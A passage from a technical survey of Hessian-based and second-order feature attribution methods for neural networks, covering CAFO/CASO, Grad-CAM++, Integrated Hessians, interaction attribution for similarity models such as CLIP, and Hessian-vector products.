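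Singla and colleagues use this to avoid storing H. They factor the middle matrix, diag(p) − ppᵀ, as LLᵀ and set B = WL, so that H = BBᵀ. The matrix BᵀB has the same nonzero eigenvalues as H but is only 1,000 × 1,000. For a ResNet-50, the whole decomposition took about 4.2 seconds on a single consumer graphics card. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) later based a training penalty on the formula, meant to make saliency maps similar for nearby inputs.

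### CAFO and CASO

Singla and colleagues look for the small change Δ to the input that would increase the loss most while altering only a limited number of features. Solving this exactly would mean trying an enormous number of feature subsets. They therefore replace the loss with its Taylor expansion and the limits with penalties. This gives two methods, context-aware first-order (CAFO) and context-aware second-order (CASO) interpretation, which choose Δ to maximise:

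CAFO: gᵀΔ − λ1‖Δ‖₁ − λ2‖Δ‖₂²

CASO: gᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ − λ1‖Δ‖₁ − λ2‖Δ‖₂²

The λ1 term penalises the sum of the absolute values of Δ's entries, which sets small entries to exactly zero. The λ2 term penalises the sum of their squares, which keeps the change small. The saliency map shows the absolute value of each entry of the best Δ.

Setting λ1 to zero isolates the effect of the Hessian, and both problems then have simple solutions:

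CAFO: Δ = g / (2λ2)

CASO: Δ = (2λ2·I − H)⁻¹ g

The CAFO map is the gradient of the loss. CASO splits this gradient into components along the eigenvectors of the Hessian H and divides each component by 2λ2 − μ, where μ is the eigenvalue, so directions with more curvature get more weight. (λ2 must exceed half the largest eigenvalue L, or the objective would have no maximum.) But if the gradient is an eigenvector of H, CASO multiplies the whole gradient by a single number. Saliency maps are rescaled for display, so the two maps are then identical.

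### Why the two maps coincide

The theorem assumes that the predicted class has probability 1 − (c − 1)ε and that every other class has the same small probability ε. Then p − y equals ε·(1 − c, 1, …, 1). Singla and colleagues show that, for small ε, the middle matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ has an eigenvector in exactly this direction, with eigenvalue cε. Of the other eigenvalues, c − 2 equal ε and one is zero. With 1,000 classes, the part of the matrix along the first eigenvector is about 32 times as large as all the rest, measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries. Dropping the rest gives

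H ≈ ggᵀ / (1 − p1)

where p1 is the probability of the predicted class. The second-order term ½ ΔᵀHΔ is then the square of the first-order term gᵀΔ, divided by 2(1 − p1). Anyone who knows the gradient and the confidence can calculate it without the Hessian.

A three-class example shows which assumptions matter. Suppose class 1 is the label and the columns of W are orthonormal, in the simplest case because the three inputs are the logits. Then g = p − y, and H is the middle matrix. If g is an eigenvector of H, multiplying g by H scales every entry by the same factor.

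| p | g | Hg | Factor for each entry | Nonzero eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05) | (−0.0135, 0.00675, 0.00675) | 0.135, 0.135, 0.135 | 0.135 and 0.05 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | (−0.6, 0.3, 0.3) | (−0.216, 0.108, 0.108) | 0.36, 0.36, 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.3 |
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | (−0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | (−0.21, 0.192, 0.018) | 0.42, 0.48, 0.18 | 0.445 and 0.135 |

In the first row the gradient is exactly the top eigenvector, although the Hessian is far from rank one. The same is true in the second row, where the network is only 40% confident. In both rows the two losing classes are equally likely. In the third row they aren't, and the gradient is about 9° away from the top eigenvector. With λ2 = 0.3, CAFO scores the three features in the ratio 5:4:1 and CASO in the ratio 11:10:1. CASO puts more weight on the difference between the two leading classes, and the third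 feature's score falls from 20% of the first feature's to 9%.

The maps can therefore match at low confidence and differ slightly at high confidence. At p = (0.98, 0.016, 0.004), the losing classes have the same 4 : 1 ratio as in the third row, and the gradient is about 4° from the top eigenvector. Real classifiers seldom spread the leftover probability evenly. For example, given a photograph of one breed of dog, they assign more probability to other breeds than to trucks. The step from the middle matrix to H also assumes that W doesn't greatly magnify the minor directions. Singla and colleagues found in simulations that the approximation improved quickly with more classes and higher confidence, but they used random weights and equal leftover probabilities.

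With only two classes, the match is exact at any confidence and for any W:

g = −(1 − p1)(w1 − w2) and H = p1(1 − p1)(w1 − w2)(w1 − w2)ᵀ

For a ReLU network with two classes, such as tumour or no tumour in a scan, the gradient and Hessian of the loss both depend on the input features only through w1 − w2, the gradient of the logit difference. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* derives the same result. CASO without the sparsity term therefore always gives the same map as the gradient for these networks.

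### Tests on ImageNet

To test the theorem, Singla and colleagues computed both maps for 1,000 random ImageNet validation images with a ResNet-50, setting λ1 to zero. They rescaled each pair of maps to the same length and plotted the distance between them against the network's confidence. The maps were nearly the same when confidence was high and differed considerably when it was low. The pattern was similar for SE-ResNet-50, a related network that is not piecewise linear because it contains sigmoid functions.

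The choice of λ2 makes this result weaker evidence for the theorem than it seems. Singla and colleagues set λ2 to L/2 + 10, so CASO divides the components of the gradient by numbers between 20 and L + 20. If L is much smaller than 20, these divisors are almost equal, and CASO reproduces the gradient map whatever the direction of the Hessian's top eigenvector. In the third row of the table, this λ2 would change the ratio only from 5 : 4 : 1 to about 5 : 4.01 : 0.99. L also shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 − p1 as confidence rises, so the maps would converge at high confidence even if the gradient and the top eigenvector pointed in different directions.

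More direct evidence of alignment comes from research on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) found a large overlap between the gradient of the loss and the top eigenvector of its Hessian. Torop and colleagues' attack on CIFAR10 images also fits the theorem, since adding the unsmoothed Hessian to the gradient barely improved the attack.

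Singla and colleagues conjectured that CASO is more faithful than CAFO when confidence is low, because CASO accounts for the model's curvature. They compared the maps by eye, without a deletion test or any other quantitative measure. *H-Sets* later reported faithfulness scores for CAFO and CASO that were identical to two decimal places in all eight combinations of network and dataset, although CASO took at least 13 times as long. That comparison used only correctly classified images, on which networks tend to be confident, so it provides little evidence about the low-confidence cases in the conjecture.

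### What the sparsity term contributes

The visible improvement in these maps came from the sparsity penalty, λ1. Singla and colleagues increased λ1 in steps and, among the maps with at least 75% of their pixels at zero, chose the one with the highest loss. The resulting maps had less background noise than the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, and followed the object's outline better. This was true of CAFO as well as CASO, so it cannot be due to the Hessian.

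They present the penalty as a way of scoring groups of features that depend on one another. In CAFO, however, it can't do this, because the objective separates into one small problem per feature, with the solution

|Δi| = max(|gi| − λ1, 0) / (2λ2)

CAFO thus subtracts a constant from the size of every gradient entry and sets any negative result to zero. The remaining entries keep the same order. Only the term ½ ΔᵀHΔ links one feature's score to another's, and in a ReLU network that term has the limits described above. A sparse map may be easier to read, but sparsity is not evidence that the method has found an interaction.

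### Grad-CAM++: higher derivatives that reduce to the first

Grad-CAM++ is another case in which higher derivatives are functions of the gradient. It modifies Grad-CAM, a popular method that explains an image classifier using the feature maps of a late convolutional layer. Each feature map is a grid of activations that respond to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average derivative of the class score with respect to its activations, adds up the weighted maps, and keeps the positive part as a heat map. A pattern that covers only a small area gets a small weight, so Grad-CAM may miss some of the objects when an image contains several.

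Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, replace the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive derivatives. Let Y be the class score, A the activation at one position, and T the sum of all activations in that feature map. With derivatives taken with respect to A, the coefficient for the position is

α = Y″ / (2Y″ + T·Y‴)

The class score has to be a smooth function, so they use Y = exp(S), where S is the logit. If the layers after the feature maps are linear or use ReLU, S has a slope s and no curvature. Then Y″ = exp(S)·s² and Y‴ = exp(S)·s³, and the exponentials cancel:

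α = s² / (2s² + T·s³) = 1 / (2 + T·s)

Computing α therefore takes one ordinary backward pass. The second and third derivatives reflect the exponential function the analyst chose, not the network. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, point out that exp(λS) would be an equally legitimate choice for any positive λ and would change the formula to 1/(2 + λTs). α would be 0/0 if the score were the logit itself.

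Lerma and Lucas also find errors in the derivation of the first formula for α. The derivation starts from one equation per class, which is too few to determine the coefficients, and then differentiates as though the coefficients were constants. They compare this to solving αx = x² by differentiating both sides and concluding that α = 2x, when the answer is α = x.

In practice, the coefficients hardly vary. When Lerma and Lucas ran 10,000 images through a VGG16 network, T·s was usually small compared with 2, so α was close to ½. In one example image, most values lay between 0.48 and 0.53. A constant factor disappears when the heat map is rescaled, so Grad-CAM++ is nearly the same as Grad-CAM with the negative derivatives set to zero. The exceptions are positions where T·s is close to −2. The denominator is almost zero there, and α reached magnitudes above a million for no meaningful reason.

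Lerma and Lucas then compared the three methods on the 4,219 images for which the network gave the correct class a probability above 0.5. They multiplied each image by its heat map, which darkens the regions the method scores as unimportant, and ran the network again. The table shows the geometric mean, over the images, of the ratio between two methods' resulting probabilities for the correct class. A ratio above 1 favours the first method.

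| Comparison | Heat maps from logit gradients | Heat maps from probability gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Positive-gradient Grad-CAM against Grad-CAM | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ against positive-gradient Grad-CAM | 1.06 | 1.01 |

Dropping the negative derivatives accounts for most of the improvement. The remaining 6% in the logit version is too consistent over 4,219 images to be due to chance, so the two methods are not quite equivalent.

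An experiment by Chattopadhyay and colleagues supports this reading. On the Pascal VOC 2007 images, the same kind of masking reduced the network's confidence by an average of 28.5% with Grad-CAM and 19.5% with Grad-CAM++. When they kept the coefficients α but also allowed negative derivatives, confidence fell by 32.4%, which is worse than with Grad-CAM. They took this as support for using only positive derivatives. It also shows that the coefficients from the higher derivatives brought no improvement by themselves.

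### What carries over to smooth networks

In a network with smooth activations or attention, the formula W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ still gives the Gauss–Newton part of the loss Hessian, where the columns of W are the logit gradients at the input. The rank-one theorem applies to that part. The full Hessian also includes the network's own curvature, which is the sum of the logits' Hessians weighted by the entries of p − y.

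As the prediction becomes more certain, the network's own curvature shrinks, because the absolute values of the entries of p − y add up to 2(1 − p1). The Gauss–Newton part shrinks at the same rate, so high confidence doesn't make the network's own curvature negligible by comparison. That curvature also needn't line up with the gradient. Both parts become small compared with a fixed λ2, which alone would make CASO and CAFO agree on confident predictions. The SE-ResNet-50 result therefore doesn't show that the theorem extends to smooth networks.

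Researchers differ on how much the second part matters. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* treats it as negligible for both inputs and weights. *Closing the Curvature Gap* (2025) derives the full weight Hessian of a transformer block and finds terms from the second derivatives of the attention softmax. These terms can make the curvature negative where the Gauss–Newton part cannot. An analyst can check a particular network with the GN-Gap, a measure from *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) that compares the full Hessian with its Gauss–Newton part. If the gap is large, the closed form does not describe the curvature, and the analyst needs Hessian–vector products instead.

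No part of the theorem applies to a logit of a smooth network, because the logit's Hessian consists entirely of the network's own curvature. The short formula for Grad-CAM++, 1/(2 + T·s), fails for a similar reason when the layers after the feature maps are smooth. Y″ is then exp(S)·(s² + S″), and the formula omits S″, the only part of the second derivative that the gradient doesn't determine.

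## From a Hessian to scores for features and pairs of features

A Hessian has one number for each pair of features, so an analyst who wants a saliency map, with one number per feature, has to divide the pair effects among single features. The analyst can instead explain the prediction with scores for pairs. Both options require a rule for assigning the effects, and different rules can produce different explanations from the same derivatives.

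### Sharing out the Taylor terms

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, start from the second-order Taylor expansion of the output around the input and evaluate it at the baseline. With Δ = x′ − x for the displacement from input to baseline, feature i receives

ai = (∂f/∂xi)·Δi + ½ Hii Δi² + Σj≠i wij Hij Δi Δj

Only the pair term HijΔiΔj has to be divided, and wij is the share that goes to feature i. Deng and colleagues require wij + wji = 1, so the two features together receive the whole term, but this condition doesn't determine how large each share is.

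Splitting the pair term equally gives x1·x2 the same scores as Integrated Gradients, but negative, because they describe the fall in output on the way to the baseline. Several popular methods leave out the pair term, so their scores for this function add up to too much. Gradient times input keeps only the first-order term, and setting one feature to zero at a time keeps the first-order term plus every higher-order term that involves only that feature.

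In their 2021 framework, Deng and colleagues extended this analysis from seven attribution methods to fourteen and worked out how the methods divide higher-order terms among features. Integrated Gradients divides a term in proportion to its exponents, so two thirds of x1²·x2 goes to x1 and one third to x2. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added, gives each feature half. In *Distributing Synergy Functions*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) use an extreme case to argue for dividing by exponents. For x1¹⁰⁰·x2 at (2, 2), the Shapley value credits both features equally, while Integrated Gradients gives x1 a share of 100/101.

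Deng and colleagues recommend methods that have a small Taylor error, follow the assignment rule above, and use a baseline that doesn't favour some features over others. For example, occluding a whole patch of an image breaks the assignment rule because every pixel in the patch receives the patch's entire effect. In their benchmarks on handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, methods that met more of these conditions tended to perform better.

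### Applying Integrated Gradients to itself

Dividing a pair term between two features hides that they acted together. Integrated Hessians, a method by Janizek and colleagues, instead gives each pair its own score. An Integrated Gradients score is itself a function of the input, so the method applies Integrated Gradients again to explain that score. The resulting score Γij measures how much feature j contributed to the importance of feature i.

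1. Write the Integrated Gradients score of feature i as a function of x: φi(x) = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.
2. Differentiate it with respect to another feature xj. The factor in front doesn't contain xj, so the derivative acts inside the integral, where the chain rule brings out a factor of α: ∂φi/∂xj = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ α · ∂²f/∂xi∂xj (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.
3. Apply Integrated Gradients to φi. This means evaluating the derivative from step 2 at the points x′ + β(x − x′), averaging over β, and multiplying by xj − x′j. At each such point the factor xi − x′i shrinks to β(xi − x′i), and the position along the path becomes αβ.

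The result for two different features is

Γij = (xi − x′i)(xj − x′j) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂xi∂xj (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

For a single feature, the factor xi − x′i in step 1 does depend on the variable of differentiation, and the product rule adds a first-order term:

Γii = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ + (xi − x′i)² · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂xi² (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

These formulas depend on α and β only through their product u = αβ, so each double integral reduces to a single one. For pairs, the Hessian at a fraction u of the way from baseline to input has weight u·ln(1/u), which peaks at about 37% of the way and is zero at the input. Integrated Hessians therefore describes curvature along the path, and the Hessian at the input, which other second-order methods use, does not affect it.

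The Hessian at an input can miss an interaction if the function has levelled off there. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on the exclusive-or function, whose output is high if exactly one of two features is on. With both features off as the baseline, Integrated Gradients scores both features zero for the input with both on, just as it does for the baseline. The Hessian at that input is zero too, because the network is flat there. Integrated Hessians gives each feature a main effect of 5.48, because either one alone would raise the output, and gives each of the two pair entries −5.48, because the effects cancel when both are on.

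### Completeness, baselines and sums

The scores inherit completeness from Integrated Gradients. All the entries Γij add up to f(x) − f(x′), and the entries in row i add up to feature i's Integrated Gradients score φi. The diagonal entry Γii is therefore φi minus the feature's interactions with all the others.

The matrix is symmetric, so each pair of features appears twice. The scores of a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sums of their scores, and two networks that compute the same function get the same scores. Methods that infer interactions from a network's weights can give such networks different scores. For example, Neural Interaction Detection uses the first layer's weights, which can differ greatly between networks with identical outputs.

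Where no single baseline is natural, Janizek and colleagues average over many. Expected Hessians draws x′ from the training data and α and β from the interval between 0 and 1:

Γij = E[(xi − x′i)(xj − x′j) · αβ · ∂²f/∂xi∂xj (x′ + αβ(x − x′))]

In a comparison of four kinds of baseline on simulated data with product interactions, averaging over many baselines identified the interactions better than using a single one. Baselines from the training data did better than random points within the features' ranges.

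In practice a sum over k × m points replaces the integral, with α = ℓ/k and β = p/m:

Γij ≈ (xi − x′i)(xj − x′j) · (1/km) · Σℓ Σp (ℓ/k)(p/m) · ∂²f/∂xi∂xj (x′ + (ℓp/km)(x − x′))

Janizek and colleagues found that fewer than 300 points, and often about 50, were enough for approximate completeness. Completeness also provides a check worth running, since any gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output is numerical error. For x1·x2 at (2, 3), a 16 × 16 grid gives 1.69 for the pair entry instead of the exact 1.5, because the formula uses the upper end of every interval. Using the midpoints would give exactly 1.5. Networks with sharper bends need more points, and replacing ReLU with SoftPlus reduces the number needed.

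### Half of the interaction goes to the single features

For x1·x2 at (2, 3), every entry of the exact matrix is 1.5. The mixed derivative is 1 everywhere and the average of αβ is ¼, so Γ12 = 2 · 3 · ¼ = 1.5. On the diagonal, the second derivative is zero, so only the first-order term remains. For x1, that term is 2 times the average of the slope 3αβ, which is also 1.5, and x2 gives the same value.

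| | x1 | x2 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| x2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

The entries sum to 6, and each row sums to that feature's Integrated Gradients score, as completeness requires. But the two pair entries account for only half of the 6. The other half appears as main effects of x1 and x2, although neither feature has an effect alone, since the output is zero whenever either one is zero.

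Lundstrom and Razaviyayn regard this as a defect. They define a pure interaction of a group of features as a function that depends on exactly those features and is zero whenever one of them is at its baseline value. Every function is a sum of such pieces in exactly one way. The piece for features i and j, which they call a synergy, is

f(both present) − f(only i) − f(only j) + f(neither)

where an absent feature, like all the features outside the pair, takes its baseline value. For the product this is 6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 6. They propose that a method which scores pairs should give a pure pair interaction entirely to its pair, a condition Integrated Hessians fails.

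The size of the leak follows from how Integrated Gradients treats a product of powers. With a baseline of zero, it multiplies the product by mi/M, where mi is feature i's exponent and M is the sum of all the exponents. The result is the same product with a new coefficient, so applying Integrated Gradients again multiplies it by another share. Integrated Hessians therefore assigns mi²/M² of the product to a single feature and 2mimj/M² to a pair, counting both the (i, j) and (j, i) entries. For x1·x2, each feature gets ¼ and the pair gets ½.

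The leak can also weaken real main effects. The polynomial x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 matches exclusive-or when each feature is 0 or 1. At (1, 1), each feature alone contributes 1 and the interaction contributes −2. Integrated Hessians gives main effects of ½ and a pair total of −1, so all three effects appear at half their true size.

If a method could report a score for every group of features, it could simply report the synergies. There are 2^d groups, though, so a method that stops at pairs must decide what to do with the larger ones. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe several ways:

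- Augmented Integrated Hessians gives single-feature and pair synergies directly to their owners and applies Integrated Hessians to what is left.
- Sum of Powers also respects the smaller synergies, but divides the larger ones among pairs only, in proportion to the pair's exponents.
- The Shapley–Taylor index divides the larger synergies equally among pairs.

The table applies these rules to x1·x2 at (2, 3) and to x1²·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), where the total is 1. Each pair's score includes both of the pair's entries in the matrix.

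| Method | x1·x2: singles | x1·x2: pair | x1²·x2·x3: singles | x1²·x2·x3: pairs 12, 13, 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1.5, 1.5 | 3 | 0.25, 0.06, 0.06 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.13 |
| Augmented Integrated Hessians | 0, 0 | 6 | 0.25, 0.06, 0.06 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.13 |
| Sum of Powers | 0, 0 | 6 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.375, 0.375, 0.25 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0, 0 | 6 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

An advantage of Integrated Hessians over the alternatives is that adding up a row gives the feature's ordinary Integrated Gradients attribution. The augmented version gives all of x1²·x2 to the pair, and that score doesn't show that Integrated Gradients would have split it two to one between x1 and x2. Janizek and colleagues, comparing their method with the Shapley–Taylor index on this point, call the choice subjective. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists, since different sets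 of reasonable conditions lead to different methods. The augmented version seems better for measuring whether and how strongly two features act jointly. The original is more natural for explaining why a feature got its score, as long as nobody reads its diagonal as the effect of a feature by itself.

### How Integrated Hessians performed

Janizek and colleagues tested whether their method finds known interactions in simulated data. They drew ten independent features from a normal distribution and picked 20 of the 45 possible pairs. The label was a weighted sum of one function of each chosen pair, with random weights. A three-layer network trained on this data explained more than 99% of the variance in the label. Each method then ranked the pairs. For each pair, from the top of the ranking down, they multiplied its part of the label by random noise, retrained the network five times and measured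 its error. The faster the error rises, the better the method has identified the pairs that matter.

They repeated the test with five functions of the two features: their product, maximum and minimum, and the hyperbolic tangent and cosine of their sum. On all five, Integrated Hessians beat the Hessian at the input, Neural Interaction Detection, Contextual Decomposition and ArchDetect, which masks features instead of differentiating. Integrated Hessians did about as well as two interaction indices derived from the Shapley value.

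This is good evidence about ranking, but it can't settle the dispute over main effects. When the label consists of products, Integrated Hessians assigns every pair the same fraction of its interaction, so it ranks the pairs correctly despite the leak. The noise also destroys a pair's whole contribution to the label, which for a function such as the hyperbolic tangent of a sum includes effects each feature has alone.

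The advantage of Integrated Hessians over the Shapley indices was speed. The researchers computed all pair scores for 1,000 inputs, using a five-layer network with 5, 50 or 500 features. At 500 features, even a rough estimate of the Shapley interaction index from 200 samples would have taken about 1,000 hours, so they didn't finish it. Integrated Hessians also became faster than several of the simpler methods as the number of features grew. They calculated that it needs more passes through the network than those methods do, but graphics cards can compute the entries of a Hessian in parallel.

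The language example compares two movie-review classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a pre-trained transformer fine-tuned on movie reviews, classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence. A small convolutional network trained from scratch classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" have a positive interaction. In the convolutional network, most interactions are negative, including those of "movie" with "not" and with "bad". The pair scores suggest that DistilBERT has learned negation and that the smaller network adds up negative words. This fits their validation accuracies, 91% and 82%, but a single sentence can't show that negation accounts for the gap.

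Other sentences show how hard pair scores can be to interpret. In "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", the adjectives interact negatively with "movie" but positively with one another. DistilBERT already classifies "a bad movie" as negative with 99.8% confidence, so more adjectives can barely lower the output further. Each additional adjective takes some of the credit for the negative prediction from the others, and the positive interactions reflect this overlap rather than positive sentiment.

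Janizek and colleagues trained a network on 12,362 measurements of how leukaemia cells from patients responded to pairs of drugs. Venetoclax was the most important feature, but its score varied a lot from sample to sample. Using Integrated Hessians, they traced part of this variation to a negative interaction with another drug, artemisinin. Separate experimental data confirmed that the two drugs work less well together than their individual effects would suggest (p = 0.0002). This result is stronger support than the sentences provide because the interaction was also found outside the model, though it covers only one pair of drugs.

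### Third order and beyond

Attribution can be applied more than twice. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* treats attribution to feature i as an operator Ai that maps one function to another. Integrated Hessians is then AiAjf, and the third-order scores are AiAjAkf. The operators are linear and their order doesn't matter. Summing the scores over one index gives the scores of the next lower order, so repeated sums of the third-order scores give the pair scores and then the single-feature scores.

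Third-order scores can distinguish functions that pair scores can't. Both x1·x2·x3 and x1·x2 + x1·x3 + x2·x3 have nonzero scores for all three pairs, but only the first has a nonzero score for the triple. The paper tests this by fitting a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model with smooth derivatives, to 500 noisy samples from the eight-input function 3x1x2x3 + x4 + x5 + x5x6 + x6x7x8. The third-order scores recovered the function's two triples. On Taipei house prices, second-order scores linked distance to the metro, number of nearby shops and latitude. That analysis covers only three houses, and the true interactions are unknown.

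At higher orders, part of an interaction still goes to scores that don't name all of its features. Each operator multiplies x1·x2·x3 by one third, so all 27 third-order scores are equal. Only six of them name all three features, so less than a quarter of this pure three-way interaction is attributed to the three features together. For x1·x2, a third application raises the share in scores that name both features from half to three quarters. The number of third-order scores grows as d³, which limits the method to models with few inputs or to a few chosen triples.

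### Models that compare two inputs

For one class of models, pairs are the natural unit of explanation. Search and retrieval systems often convert each of two inputs into a vector, its embedding, and score their similarity by the dot product:

f(a, b) = g(a)ᵀh(b)

Sentence encoders use the same network for both texts, whereas CLIP, a family of models that match images to captions, uses one network for the image and another for the text. A gradient can show which parts of an image raise its similarity to the caption, but not which words those parts match.

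The mixed second derivative shows exactly this. Differentiating once with respect to part i of the first input and once with respect to part j of the second gives

∂²f/∂ai∂bj = Σk (∂gk/∂ai)(∂hk/∂bj)

The right-hand side contains only first derivatives. The curvature comes from the multiplication in the dot product, so this part of the Hessian is nonzero even if both networks use ReLU, and it doesn't need smoothing. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) points out that the two main methods for such models both multiply two matrices of this kind, one per input. They differ in how they compute the matrices.

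In *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020) first apply the formula directly. For ReLU networks without bias terms, multiplying each mixed derivative by ai and bj gives scores that add up exactly to the similarity. This is equivalent to computing gradient times input for every coordinate of both embeddings, and it has the same problem with noise. Their method, BiLRP, replaces these gradients with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that favours positive weights.

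One experiment compared three ways to score pairs of features on a task where the correct explanation was known. A network learned to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences with almost no error, so the explanation should connect only the matching digits. Squared second derivatives did poorly. Multiplying the second derivatives by the inputs worked much better but produced some incorrect negative scores, most of which BiLRP removed.

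The researchers also used BiLRP to study face similarity in VGG-16, a network trained to classify ordinary photographs. Similarity in its last feature layer depended on a few details such as the eyes or nose, while similarity in a middle layer drew on more of the face. This led them to suspect that the last layer had discarded too much information to tell people apart. When they tested this on faces from 605 people, a simple classifier identified 62% of the test faces from the middle layer and only 19% from the last.

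Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extend Integrated Gradients to two inputs instead. They start from the difference

f(a, b) − f(ra, b) − f(a, rb) + f(ra, rb)

where ra and rb are baselines. It has the same form as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's pair synergy, with one whole text in the role of each feature. Writing it as a double integral of the mixed derivative, and averaging the first derivatives of each network along its own path, gives the score for parts i and j:

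Aij = (ai − ra,i) · (JaᵀJb)ij · (bj − rb,j)

Here Ja and Jb are the averaged matrices of first derivatives. For the product of a = 2 and b = 3, the score is 6. The pair receives the whole interaction because each input has its own path and the single-input effects have already cancelled in the difference.

The scores add up to the similarity only if the baseline has zero similarity to every input. Möller and colleagues achieved this by shifting the embeddings and retraining the model, which lowered its best rank correlation with the benchmark's similarity labels from 0.876 to 0.859. The top 5% of word-piece pairs added up to 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. Getting it below 5 points took at least 78% of all pairs. A short list of the strongest pairs can therefore misrepresent why two sentences scored as similar.

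In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) left CLIP unchanged and accepted an approximate total. They took about 3,500 image–caption pairs from COCO, a dataset in which people have drawn boxes around the objects. For each object mentioned in a caption, they found the image patch with the highest score for those words. With OpenAI's CLIP model, the patch lay inside the object's box in 79.0% of cases. Interaction-CAM, a simpler gradient method and the best of the alternatives, reached 54.6%.

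Agreement with human boxes depends on the model as well as the explanation. For a CLIP model trained on a different dataset, LAION, the figure rose from 63.3% to 83.2% after fine-tuning on COCO, with the same explanation method. Agreement with boxes also measures how plausible an explanation looks to people more than how faithful it is to the model. In a deletion test on image patches, where a smaller area is better, Moeller and colleagues' method scored 16.3, compared with 20.5 for a random order and 21.0 for Interaction-CAM. Interaction-CAM, which was second best at finding the objects, was slightly worse than chance at finding the patches that the model relied on.

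In images with two different objects, the words for an object had a positive score with its own box in 97.1% of cases and a negative score with the other object's box in 65.6%. CLIP therefore often lowers the similarity when a word and a region don't match, which a map of the image alone could not show. For all these CLIP results, Moeller and colleagues saved computation by explaining the similarity in terms of the networks' second-last layer, where each position has already mixed in information from the rest of the image or caption. A high score for a word and a patch therefore doesn't prove that the model used the pixels in that patch.

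## Computing Hessian information in large networks

If a model represents each token by 4,096 numbers, a 512-token prompt has about 2.1 million input coordinates. The Hessian of a single output then has about 4.4 trillion entries. At 32 bits each, they take up 17.6 terabytes, which would not fit in the combined memory of 200 graphics cards with 80 gigabytes each. Using the matrix's symmetry only halves the storage. Methods for large networks therefore never form the matrix. They compute its products with chosen vectors and derive the required information from those products. Each product takes about as much computation as a few gradients.

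### Hessian–vector products

The Hessian describes how the gradient changes, so its product with a vector v is the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves along v:

Hv = d/dr ∇f(x + rv), evaluated at r = 0

For x1·x2 at (2, 3), the gradient at x + rv is (3 + r·v2, 2 + r·v1), and its derivative with respect to r is Hv = (v2, v1). Hv has only as many entries as the input, so it takes 8.4 megabytes for the 512-token prompt.

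Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, showed how to compute this product exactly. The paper deals with weights, but the procedure for inputs is the same:

1. Run the network forward on x. Alongside every intermediate value, compute its rate of change as the input moves along v. At the input, this rate is v itself.
2. Run the backward pass that computes the gradient. Alongside every intermediate gradient, compute its rate of change by the ordinary product and chain rules.
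3. The backward pass ends with ∇f(x), and the rate of change computed alongside it is Hv.

Step 2 uses the activation function's second derivative. Let a be a neuron's weighted sum, σ its activation function, and g the gradient with respect to its output. The ordinary backward pass computes σ′(a)·g. Its rate of change is σ″(a)·ȧ·g + σ′(a)·ġ, where a dot marks a rate of change. For ReLU, software sets σ″ to zero, so it returns a Hessian-vector product of exactly zero for a logit of a ReLU network, without a warning.

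### Time, memory and accuracy

Automatic differentiation has a forward mode, which carries rates of change from input to output, and a reverse mode, which is ordinary backpropagation. Three combinations of them give an exact product efficiently:

- Forward-over-reverse is Pearlmutter's procedure: forward mode applied to the computation of the gradient.
- Reverse-over-reverse computes the gradient, takes its dot product with v, and backpropagates through the whole calculation. It has to store the intermediate values of the gradient computation as well as those of the network. Pearlmutter credits Werbos with deriving this version in 1988.
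- Reverse-over-forward computes the dot product ∇f(x)ᵀv in forward mode and then backpropagates once.

Using forward mode twice is far slower. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) estimates that it takes time on the order of KP³ for a network with K layers of width P, compared with KP² for the other three methods. According to the book, forward-over-reverse is preferable in principle, but it recommends timing all three.

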